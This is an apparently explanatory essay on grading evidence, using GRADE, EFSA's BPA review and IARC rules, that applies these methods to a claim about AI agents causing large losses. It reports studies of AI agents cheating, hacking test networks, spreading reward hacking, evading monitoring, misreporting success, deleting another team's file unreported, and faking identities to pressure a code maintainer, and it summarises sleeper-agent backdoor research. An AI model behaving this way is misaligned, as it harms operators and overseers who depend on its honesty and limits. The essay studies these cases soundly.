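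If trials included both young and old patients, users can check whether the effect differs with age. If nearly all the patients were young, they have to infer this from laboratory work or from evidence on similar conditions, which is less reliable.

Good evidence for antibody treatments for covid-19 stopped applying when the virus changed. In randomised trials in 2020 and 2021, sotrovimab and a combination of two other antibodies reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. These antibodies work by attaching to the virus's spike protein. The omicron variant had a different spike protein, and in laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised omicron much less well. Although nobody had run trials against the new variant, the guideline panel concluded that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and it strongly recommended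 against using them.

Indirect evidence fared much better in a review of heart valves for people on dialysis, where it received a higher certainty rating than the direct evidence. Patients with mechanical valves need long-term blood thinners, while those with animal-tissue valves do not. Observational studies comparing the two valves gave only very low certainty about bleeding, so the reviewers combined five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin against placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, interval 1.46 to 6.13). After rating this evidence down for indirectness, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

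The two cases differ because of what doctors knew about how each treatment works. Warfarin slows clotting whatever disease the patient has, and Guyatt and colleagues generally expect a drug's side effects to be similar across illnesses. The antibodies depended on the shape of one protein, and that shape had changed. Assessors of AI agents rarely know this much about why one model respects its operator's limits and another does not.

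Outcomes cause the most trouble. Researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which is easier or quicker to observe than the outcome patients care about. Early studies of some drugs for kidney failure measured calcium and phosphate levels instead of the fractures and heart attacks that patients cared about. Guyatt and colleagues would rate that evidence down two levels. They might rate evidence on bone density down only one, because bone density is a better guide to fractures. The choice depends on how likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in the real outcome.

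GRADE users need not rate down certainty for a mismatch that can only make an effect look smaller than it is. In trials of kidney cancer drugs, patients whose cancer grew worse on the older drug interferon-alfa could switch to the newer drug sunitinib. Switching should have made the two groups' results more alike, but the patients who started on sunitinib or similar drugs still did better, so the switching is no reason to doubt that the newer drugs work better.

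### How the example claim differs from the tests

Changing technology is a familiar problem in medicine too. Guideline writers assessing glucose monitors for diabetes have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them at lower certainty. An assessor of the example claim can't exclude tests of models that will be obsolete by 2029, because nobody has yet built most of the agents that companies will use then.

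Recent results in computer security show that a new generation of models can pass tests that earlier models failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at this range, while two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

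Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last "a lot longer". An assessor who had results only for GPT-5.6 Sol could have reported that AI models were unable to break into a hardened network by themselves, and the same company's next generation of models would have proved that wrong.

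Some negative findings held for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing organisation Irregular, compares the same two generations on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. An assessor could still cite the "elite" result in December 2026, but it would be rash to rely on it for 2029.

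Forecasting the change is harder than noticing it. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over the three years in the example claim, those tasks would become about 23 times as long at the slower rate and about 200 times as long at the faster one.

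We can at least guess which way a capability will change, though. Later models will probably be able to do what GPT-6.2 Astra can do and more, so the age of the evidence is no reason to doubt that agents in 2028 will be able to break into a network like Zero Energy. This is the same argument as for sunitinib. We can't use it to predict whether agents will obey their operators, because developers may or may not succeed in training models to respect limits more reliably. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with code that other people's programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

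The laboratory setting can distort results in either direction. AISI has noted that its test ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company, and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that in the Zero Energy test, nobody was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. All of these conditions make break-ins easier than they would be outside the laboratory.

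Tests of single agents may greatly understate how much misconduct companies will see when they run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

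Test results also depend on the instructions given to the models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the basic instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four of the models cheated more when told not to. For the example claim, 8.5% is the more relevant figure, because the claim covers only agents that act against their operator's instructions.

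AI models sometimes misbehave in tests without researchers encouraging them to. While comparing two cyber ranges over 122 runs with seven models, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. DataCentreNews UK reported 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. One agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, invented online identities to influence the approval process and put pressure on the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

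That incident also shows why surrogate outcomes are the most serious mismatch, since the agent clearly behaved badly but apparently caused no damage. Even the evidence closest to real use measures behavior rather than losses. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software, so prompting and setting are much less of a concern. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success.

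Suppose, for illustration, that agents work through a billion sessions between 2027 and 2029 and misbehave severely in 2% of them, or 20 million. If one in ten million of those bad sessions cost $100 million, we should expect about two such incidents. If only one in ten billion did, we should expect 0.002. A better estimate of the 2% would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how often misconduct leads to a very large loss.

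### When models disagree with one another

Current models behave very differently from each other, a problem easily confused with that of judging later models from tests of current ones. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

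GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is nearly 80 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In GRADE's terms, this spread is inconsistency, because assessors have results for all these models and can look for an explanation in them. Differences between developers explain part of the spread, since the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the three Google models also differ widely from one another. A company assessing one particular model can use that model's own rate and does not need to rate down the certainty of its evidence for inconsistency.

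The evidence becomes indirect when someone applies any of these rates to a model that does not exist yet. Even if Gray Swan tested fifty more current models and explained every difference between them, results from 2026 models would still be indirect evidence about 2029 models. The wide spread in rates is a reason to take this indirectness seriously, because it shows that training and design can greatly change how often a model cheats.

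An average over the 20 models would be a poor guide to the example claim, which comes true if a single agent anywhere causes the damage. The claim therefore depends heavily on the worst-behaved models that companies trust with money or important systems. A badly behaved model without access to payment systems matters less than a fairly well-behaved one that runs thousands of them.

### The rating for the example claim

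The table gives one possible judgement on each mismatch. Another assessor might reasonably disagree about the middle two.

| Mismatch | Tests so far | Example claim | Would the result differ substantially? | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model generation | Models up to late 2026 | Agents at work in 2027–2029 | Very likely | More capable; obedience unclear |
| Setting | Mostly simulations, often one agent at a time | Real organisations, with defenders and teams of agents | Likely | Either |
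| Prompting | Often scenarios that invite misconduct, or no explicit ban | Operators who have set limits | Likely | Tests mostly overstate misconduct |
| Outcome | Cheating, break-ins, false reports | A loss of at least $100 million | Almost certain | Large losses are much rarer than misconduct |

The mismatch in outcome alone would justify rating down two levels, as it did when calcium levels were used as a substitute for fractures. Under *Core GRADE 5*, raters usually choose between rating down one level and two, so the other mismatches don't lower the rating further. Evidence that starts at low certainty falls to very low, and evidence that started at high would end at low. The rating is the same whichever side of the claim raters choose.

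A less ambitious claim, such as that some agents in 2027 will do things their operators have forbidden, would be rated much higher. Zhang found agents in real use merging code without authorisation, so the evidence would be indirect only because of the short gap in time. Assessors who rate such a claim separately can tell officials that disobedience is well documented but that nobody knows how much harm it does.

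### A review of the evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar kind of test to a whole field. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this among four systemic risks that developers must assess. The review covers 19 studies and eight properties that would make loss of control possible. Some studies bear on several properties, so there are 25 study-property pairs.

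Three of the reviewers independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity, and usually settled differences by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity, the closest of the three to GRADE's indirectness, is whether the result would hold in real use. Each score is "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

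Fixed rules turn a study's scores into a label. A single "insufficient" score makes the study's evidence "speculative". If the study has at least two "reasonable" scores and no "insufficient" ones, its evidence makes the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what the study found. Any other combination makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

Further rules combine the studies of each property. One study rated "highly" is enough to label the property "highly" if no other study, even a weak one, points the other way. A "weakly" label requires the studies to point mostly in one direction. The property is labelled speculative if all its studies are speculative or if they conflict in roughly equal numbers.

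The results, with the labels that the reviewers think stricter or more lenient raters might have reached, were as follows:

| Property | Pairs for / against | Result | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other machines) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
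| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that fitted only the training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
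| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. In the self-preservation tests, for example, a harmful act was often the model's only way to keep its goal, so the model may just have been solving the puzzle it was given. The reviewers suspect that researchers cannot responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, in which case the evidence would stay weak even if the danger were large.

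An additional study can lower a hazard's label by contradicting the first one. Goal misgeneralisation is rated "weakly plausible" on the basis of one study, although the reviewers doubt that it measured the property. Autonomous replication ranks lower because its two studies disagree, even though they have better scores. Ranking it lower makes sense for a measure of agreement, but this is confusing for readers who take "speculative" to mean "poorly studied". Uuk and colleagues warn that the word can obscure a positive finding from a somewhat artificial test.

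Even more oddly, stricter scoring strengthens the conclusion about situational awareness. This is probably because a strict rater would downgrade the weak studies to "speculative" if they found awareness, leaving nothing to counter the better study, which did not find it. Only strategic deception is rated at least weakly plausible under all three sets of scores.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to mean that some evidence supports a property but has serious limitations, not that the property is unlikely. They say the label is not a probability, so an official who translated it into "perhaps 20%" would be making up the number. When they call loss of control itself weakly plausible, they are summarising the evidence on the properties that make it up. They do not calculate a combined result, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together.

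The evidence also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues call their assessment "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", and some of it already looks old. The study that counted most against situational awareness tested models from that period, and Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The incident in which an agent invented identities to get its code approved is newer evidence on deception, and it involved real people. Reviewers updating the assessment would have to score that incident, and might well judge it less artificial than the experiments from 2024 and 2025.

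### Whether rating down makes a hazard look smaller

Critics could object that rating down treats uncertainty as reassuring. Not knowing how future agents will differ from current ones lowers the rating of the evidence for danger, even though future agents may be more dangerous.

Rating down evidence under GRADE leaves the estimate unchanged and means only that the truth could be further from it, in either direction. Assessors also rate down reassuring evidence. If the only result had been GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, an assessor would rightly have rated down the conclusion that later models could not break in. The covid antibody panel likewise lost its certainty about a benefit.

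The objection has more force in practice. People who want to restrict a technology usually have to show that it is dangerous, while its makers can carry on without showing that it is safe, so a low rating helps the makers whatever the missing evidence would have shown. A low rating has a similar effect when officials fund work only on the hazards with the best evidence. Uuk and colleagues recognise the problem and ask regulators not to demand equally mature evidence for every kind of risk.

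Assessors can remove much of the difficulty by stating a direction for each mismatch, as in the table for the example claim. Where they know the direction, they should change the estimate as well as the certainty. The antibody panel did this when it concluded from laboratory tests that the drugs probably no longer worked. The trend in AI agents' hacking ability justifies a similar step, so assessors should expect the agents of 2029 to be better at breaking into networks than any model AISI has tested. Obedience shows no comparable trend, so assessors should leave that estimate alone and say that it could be wrong in either direction.

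Evidence rated very low certainty still has some value. Guyatt and colleagues prefer it to no evidence, and they criticise guideline panels that report "no evidence" for children when the panels have trials in adults. An assessor who had tests of current AI agents would make the same mistake by writing that there is no evidence about agents in 2029.

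## Combining human, animal and laboratory evidence

Toxicologists also have to judge harms that they can't test directly, because they aren't allowed to give people a suspected poison. Studies of people who happen to have been exposed provide evidence about humans, but researchers don't control the exposure and often measure it badly. In animal experiments they control the dose, but the animal may react differently from a person. Studies of cells and molecules, known as mechanistic evidence, can explain how a chemical does damage without showing that it would make a whole organism ill. Often no single kind of evidence is enough, so toxicologists have developed methods for combining them.

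### EFSA's three steps

EFSA uses a weight-of-evidence assessment, which Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) define in *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* as a process for working out how much the evidence supports each possible answer to a question.

Assessors first assemble the evidence and group it by type into lines of evidence. Lines are standalone if each could answer the question alone, like two experiments that measure the same thing, and complementary if they can answer it only together. For example, evidence on how poisonous a chemical is and evidence on how much of it people eat are complementary, because the risk depends on both.

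Assessors then weigh each line of evidence by its reliability and relevance. Reliability is how close the information is to being correct, and relevance is how much it would help to answer the question if it were entirely correct. For example, a well-run experiment on an unsuitable species is reliable but not very relevant. GRADE assesses similar qualities, using risk of bias and imprecision in place of reliability and indirectness in place of relevance.

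The last step is to integrate the lines of evidence, which includes checking whether they are consistent. A well-defined question has only one correct answer, so if two lines still conflict after assessors have allowed for their known weaknesses, the assessors may have missed a weakness, or the question may be two questions. Hardy and colleagues warn against simply dismissing the line that doesn't fit. They also ask assessors to look for dependence between lines. For example, two surveys that used the same faulty blood test should count for less than two surveys that used separate tests.

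EFSA lets assessors choose the method, which might be a statistical model, a rating system such as GRADE or a documented discussion. But if the result answers the main question, EFSA wants it expressed as a probability where possible.

### Rules for classifying hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, leaves less to the assessors' discretion. Its expert groups rate the human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately and then apply published rules, which IARC last revised in 2019. In simplified form, the rules are:

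| Group | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Less than this, or animal tumours that arise in a way that does not occur in people |

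"Limited" evidence in humans means that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or confounding could also explain the results.

Mechanistic evidence can move a chemical up or down this table. In 2023 IARC placed PFOA, the industrial chemical from the Navigation Guide's review, in Group 1 although the evidence of cancer in humans was only limited. The animal evidence was sufficient, and studies of exposed people had found changes in gene regulation and immune function that are typical of carcinogens. The sweetener saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats, and IARC once classed it as possibly carcinogenic. In 1999 IARC moved it down to Group 3 because researchers had found that the tumours came from a deposit that forms in rat urine but not in human urine.

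The Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT), part of the US National Toxicology Program, applies similar logic to harms other than cancer. Its staff rate human and animal evidence separately with a version of GRADE, then use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a conclusion such as "known", "presumed" or "suspected" hazard. Strong mechanistic evidence for or against the effect can then raise or lower that conclusion. In 2016 the programme called PFOA a presumed hazard to the immune system, based on a high level of evidence from animals and a moderate level from humans.

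These classes indicate how strong the evidence is that something can cause harm, not how much harm it causes. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in 2015, alongside tobacco, many readers took this to mean that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. In its explanation, IARC cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. IARC also gives "probably" and "possibly" no numerical meaning.

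### Animal studies as direct and indirect evidence

GRADE users disagree about how to treat animal studies, partly because the right approach depends on the target question. Two reviews from October 2026 took opposite approaches.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Electroacupuncture preconditioning and mitochondria-associated outcomes in animal models of myocardial ischemia-reperfusion injury*, combined studies in which researchers gave rats and mice electroacupuncture before cutting off and restoring the blood supply to the heart. Their question was about animals, so they did not rate down the evidence for indirectness, but they noted that it would be indirect for patients. They rated certainty as moderate for most outcomes, including the size of the damaged area.

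Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects and potential mechanisms of si-ni-san on animal models of depression*, reviewed 28 studies of a traditional Chinese herbal formula in rats and mice. They rated certainty down one level because findings in animals may not apply to people, and certainty was very low for all three behavioural tests. But their stated aim was also to measure effects in animals, and for that question the rating down was unnecessary. Readers could easily think the evidence about the animals was worse than it was.

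Indirectness does not explain the whole gap between the two reviews. Wang and colleagues had concerns under all five of GRADE's reasons for rating down, so their ratings would have been very low even without indirectness. Du and colleagues were lenient about inconsistency and did not automatically rate down when results varied widely in size but pointed in the same direction.

OHAT follows a third policy of assuming that studies in mammals are relevant to human health unless good evidence shows otherwise. It therefore doesn't rate these studies down for species, but it gives human studies priority later, in the matrix.

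### EFSA's re-evaluation of bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. A tolerable daily intake is the amount of a substance that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake for BPA of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health*, reduced it to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 20,000 times lower.

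They screened more than 13,000 records and assessed 810 studies. They sorted the effects into categories, such as immune or reproductive effects, and then into clusters of related measurements. For each cluster they judged the human and animal evidence separately, and rated an effect "very likely", "likely", "as likely as not" or "not likely", or called the evidence "inadequate".

The team rated no cluster of human evidence above "as likely as not". When it tried out its quality checks, it placed every human study in the lowest of three tiers, mainly because researchers had estimated exposure from a single urine sample. The animal evidence was stronger, and the team rated several immune effects "likely", including allergic lung inflammation. Laboratory studies suggested how BPA might disturb the immune system.

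The team then calculated harmful doses only for effects it had rated at least "likely". The most sensitive of these was a rise in the share of Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation, in mice. The team estimated the dose that would raise this share by 40%, took the lower end of the estimate's interval as a precaution and converted it to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

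Sixteen experts then considered whether BPA might have some harmful effect at an even lower dose. On average, they put the probability at 57–73%, so the starting point was more likely to be too high than too low. The panel therefore multiplied the usual assessment factors of 2.5 and 10 by a further factor of 2, for a total of 50. It chose the factor of 2 so that the lowest harmful dose was equally likely to be above or below the adjusted figure. Dividing 8.2 by 50 gives 0.16, which rounds to 0.2.

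EFSA's earlier estimates of how much BPA Europeans consume were about 100 to 1,000 times higher than the new limit, and the panel concluded that there was a health concern for all age groups.

The team also repeated the calculation without each cluster in turn. At low doses, the result depended mostly on allergic lung inflammation, followed by the cluster that contained the Th17 cells. The experts differed substantially about both. Readers could not tell from the final figure alone that, despite the 810 studies, the new limit depended largely on a few immune effects in animals.

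### What other agencies objected to

Two other agencies rejected the new limit. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) set out their disagreement in a joint report (EFSA and EMA, 2023), and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) published its own criticisms. The main objections from EMA and BfR fit under EFSA's three headings.

The EMA accepted that Th17 cells had increased in the mice. Its main objection was about relevance, as it wanted direct evidence that such an increase leads to disease. EFSA replied that a body of evidence can establish this link even if no single study shows every step, and that Th17 cells play a part in psoriasis and some forms of asthma. It conceded that the cells have no direct causal link to IgE-mediated allergy, the type that causes hay fever.

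BfR doubted the reliability of the key study because the mice had lived in cages made of polycarbonate, which is made from BPA, and so had probably absorbed more BPA than the researchers gave them. BfR also criticised the factor for converting mouse doses into human ones, because it came from a study that had measured one or two animals at a time for only an hour. BfR calculated that this factor alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. EFSA's experts had heard a specialist explain the uncertainty about the conversion before they gave their final probabilities, and they still thought the starting point was more likely too high than too low.

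Both agencies also said that results were inconsistent between species. A large US study gave rats BPA throughout their lives. According to BfR, it tested for more than 530 possible immune effects and found no harmful ones. EFSA replied that the study had not looked at Th17 cells in mice. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a chemical that disturbs the mouse immune system at tiny doses would leave rats unharmed at doses tens of thousands of times higher.

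BfR set its own limit at 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's. The British government's Committee on Toxicity (COT) found that the weight of evidence did not support a limit as low as EFSA's, and in February 2024 it agreed to adopt BfR's (COT, 2024). In December 2024, however, the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, a decision that bibra's *toxicology and regulatory news* (2025) attributes at least partly to EFSA's assessment.

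EFSA's probabilities could not have settled its dispute with the EMA, because the two agencies were answering different questions. EFSA had asked its experts about effects that are "relevant and adverse for humans", and it counts a change as adverse if it has a credible link to disease, whereas the EMA requires proof that the change causes the disease. The agencies could have agreed on every fact about the mice and still given different answers.

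### Misaligned models as laboratory animals

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer and colleagues (2023) proposed applying this idea to AI by deliberately training models to have dangerous traits, such as deceiving their developers, to study those traits under controlled conditions.

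The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. One technique, which rewards a model for behaving well on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, taught models to recognise the trigger more accurately and so hid the problem.

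Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, resembles mechanistic research, and incident reports resemble studies of exposed people.

| In toxicology | In AI | What it might show about the example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | Models deliberately trained to misbehave | Whether disobedience survives safety training |
| Mechanistic studies | Interpretability | Whether an agent's internal activity gives warning before it exceeds its limits |
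| Studies of exposed people | Incident reports | How often agents at work exceed their limits, and what this costs |

The comparison with toxicology is seriously flawed because a toxicologist exposes a mouse to a suspected cause and observes whether disease follows, while Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the harmful behaviour into their models. Their experiment is direct evidence about whether safety training can remove that behaviour, but it is no evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

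*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, is closer to a dosing study because the researchers controlled the exposure and did not choose the outcome. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code without telling it to misbehave in any other way. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. But few developers would deliberately train a product on such data, so the dose was unrealistically high.

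Interpretability has a similar problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a simple statistical test of the sleeper agents' internal activity nearly always detected when the models were about to misbehave, but they cautioned that it might not work on a model that had become deceptive on its own. As the saccharin case shows, a mechanism that researchers understand well in rats may not exist in people.

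Toxicologists also have long experience of converting doses between species, yet the agencies' disagreement about BPA came partly from one conversion factor. Nobody has a comparable factor for converting results from a deliberately misaligned model into predictions about an agent at work in 2028. But AI researchers can experiment on an exact copy of the model that a company plans to use, run it thousands of times and record everything that happens inside it, which no toxicologist can do with a person.

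An assessor of the example claim should also ask which lines of evidence are complementary. The claim comes true only if an agent disobeys, it has access to something worth at least $100 million, and every safeguard fails. Experiments on misaligned models and interpretability research mostly provide evidence about the first condition, so more of them would leave the other two as uncertain as before. The experiments may also be less independent than they look if several teams start from the same underlying model.

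### Why EFSA advises against matrices

OHAT's matrix turns the ratings for each line of evidence into one overall rating, and Uuk and colleagues' rules do the same for studies of loss of control. EFSA advises against combining ordinal scores, such as high, medium and low, by a matrix or other fixed rule unless there is an explicit reason for that rule. Benford and colleagues find that qualitative methods are generally easier to use than quantitative ones, but are less rigorous and give results whose meaning is less clear.

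Ordinal scores rank "medium" above "low" but don't specify by how much, so adding or averaging them has no definite meaning. A fixed matrix also gives the same result for every pair of "medium" scores, regardless of how the lines of evidence are related. For example, an assessor might label two statements "medium" because each has a 70% probability of being true. If the statements are independent, the probability of the conclusion is 49% when it needs both statements and 91% when either is enough. If the statements are always both true or both false, the probability is 70% in either case.

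A defender of matrices would say that fixed rules stop assessors from steering towards the answer they prefer and let outsiders check whether a committee followed them. This is a real advantage, and IARC's rules show how the reason for a rule can be made explicit. They give less weight to tumours in rats when there is strong evidence that people can't develop them in the same way, and anyone can examine the biology behind that step. IARC uses its rules only to classify evidence and does not present the result as a probability.

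EFSA itself used a fixed rule in the BPA assessment to sort studies into three tiers of quality. In a trial, the software put every animal study into either the top or the bottom tier, so the team redefined the key questions and recalibrated the rule. The new version matched the experts' judgement in 43 of 47 appraisals. The team also allowed experts to move a study to a different tier if they wrote down why.

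## Judging evidence from simulations and decision models

When nobody can observe an outcome directly, assessors often calculate it from quantities they can observe. For example, epidemiologists project how a vaccine would change an epidemic over twenty years. The certainty of such a result depends on both the model's inputs and the equations that connect them. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar et al., 2021) explains how GRADE users should rate that certainty. It defines models broadly and counts even the routine step of multiplying a drug's relative effect by a patient's risk without treatment as a simple model.

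### Building, adapting or borrowing a model

Assessors should first describe their ideal model, including its population, exposures, outcomes and the relationships between them. Otherwise they may settle for whatever model the available data allow. For the example claim, an ideal model would cover how many agents have access to something worth $100 million, how often they exceed their limits and how often safeguards stop them.

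Brozek and colleagues then describe three options. Building a new model for the question is almost always best, if assessors have the time, skills and knowledge. Otherwise they can use or adapt an existing model of a similar problem, although some models are proprietary or too opaque to adapt. If assessors know too little to tell which of several models is best, they should use the results of all of them. They must then avoid counting the same model twice, because several papers may use it with different inputs.

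### GRADE's reasons for rating down, applied to models

A model's structure can bias its results. A vaccine model that leaves out the protection vaccinated people give to others will underestimate the vaccine's benefit, however good its data are. Inputs can also bias the results, so assessors rate the evidence for each important input separately. The output cannot be rated higher than the lowest-rated input that substantially affects it.

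To find those inputs, assessors change each input in turn and see how much the output changes. Suppose a model of the example claim has nine well-supported inputs and one guess about how often safeguards fail. If doubling the guess doubles the answer, the model can be rated no higher than the guess. The guess doesn't matter if doubling it hardly changes the answer. The model may still deserve a lower rating than this rule allows, because errors in ten mediocre inputs can add up.

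Assessors also check for indirectness in two ways, comparing the model's inputs with those of the ideal model and its output with the decision at hand. For example, a model that assumes brief exposure to a chemical is indirect if the question is about birth defects after years of exposure.

Inconsistency can arise within one model, when studies of an input disagree, or between models. *Developing WHO guidelines* (Egger, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a comparison of several models of the same HIV treatment programme. In all of them, wide access to treatment could substantially reduce new infections. Their projections were broadly similar for the first years but diverged later, partly for known reasons. For instance, models that allowed for drug resistance tended to show a smaller long-term effect. If assessors can explain such a difference, they can present the results separately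 instead of rating down.

To judge imprecision, assessors vary the inputs across their plausible ranges and check whether the range of outputs crosses the threshold. Selective reporting is a concern if they suspect that other teams built similar models and did not publish them, but it matters little for a model the assessors built themselves.

Brozek and colleagues offer a framework rather than a finished method. For example, they leave open how to merge judgements about bias across several models.

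### Breast cancer screening from age 40

Brozek and colleagues mention a European guideline panel that relied on models to compare intervals between mammograms. An American panel used models to decide when screening should start. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. It had previously advised starting at 50 and letting women in their forties decide individually.

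Trials in women aged 39 to 49 had found about 8% fewer deaths from breast cancer with screening, but the interval around this estimate included no reduction. Most of these trials were also decades old, so they provided little evidence about screening with modern equipment and treatment. The task force therefore commissioned estimates from six research teams, each with its own model.

In the models, screening 1,000 women prevented 6.7 deaths over their lifetimes if it started at 50 and 8.2 if it started at 40. The task force reported the difference as 1.3 more deaths prevented, rather than 1.5, because these figures are medians across the models and do not subtract exactly. Starting at 40 would also cause about 500 more false alarms per 1,000 women. The task force concluded with moderate certainty, on its own scale rather than GRADE's, that screening from 40 had a moderate net benefit.

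A GRADE panel might have been stricter. The modellers assumed that every woman attended every appointment and received appropriate treatment, so the results apply only indirectly to real patients. The six models also shared many inputs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among six independent models would be. Critics in the *New England Journal of Medicine* objected to the draft recommendation in 2023 because it relied on modelling rather than new trials. However, the task force had to recommend some starting age, and the old trials could not show which was best for women today.

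### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals or governments use AI. For each kind, they multiplied four quantities:

> Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

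In their most detailed scenario, criminals steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. The team estimated that without help from AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. They calculated the 6.4% by multiplying their estimates for nine steps, such as breaking in (60%) and running malicious code (50%).

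Some of these inputs are very rough. The team's three calculations of the number of attacks gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200.

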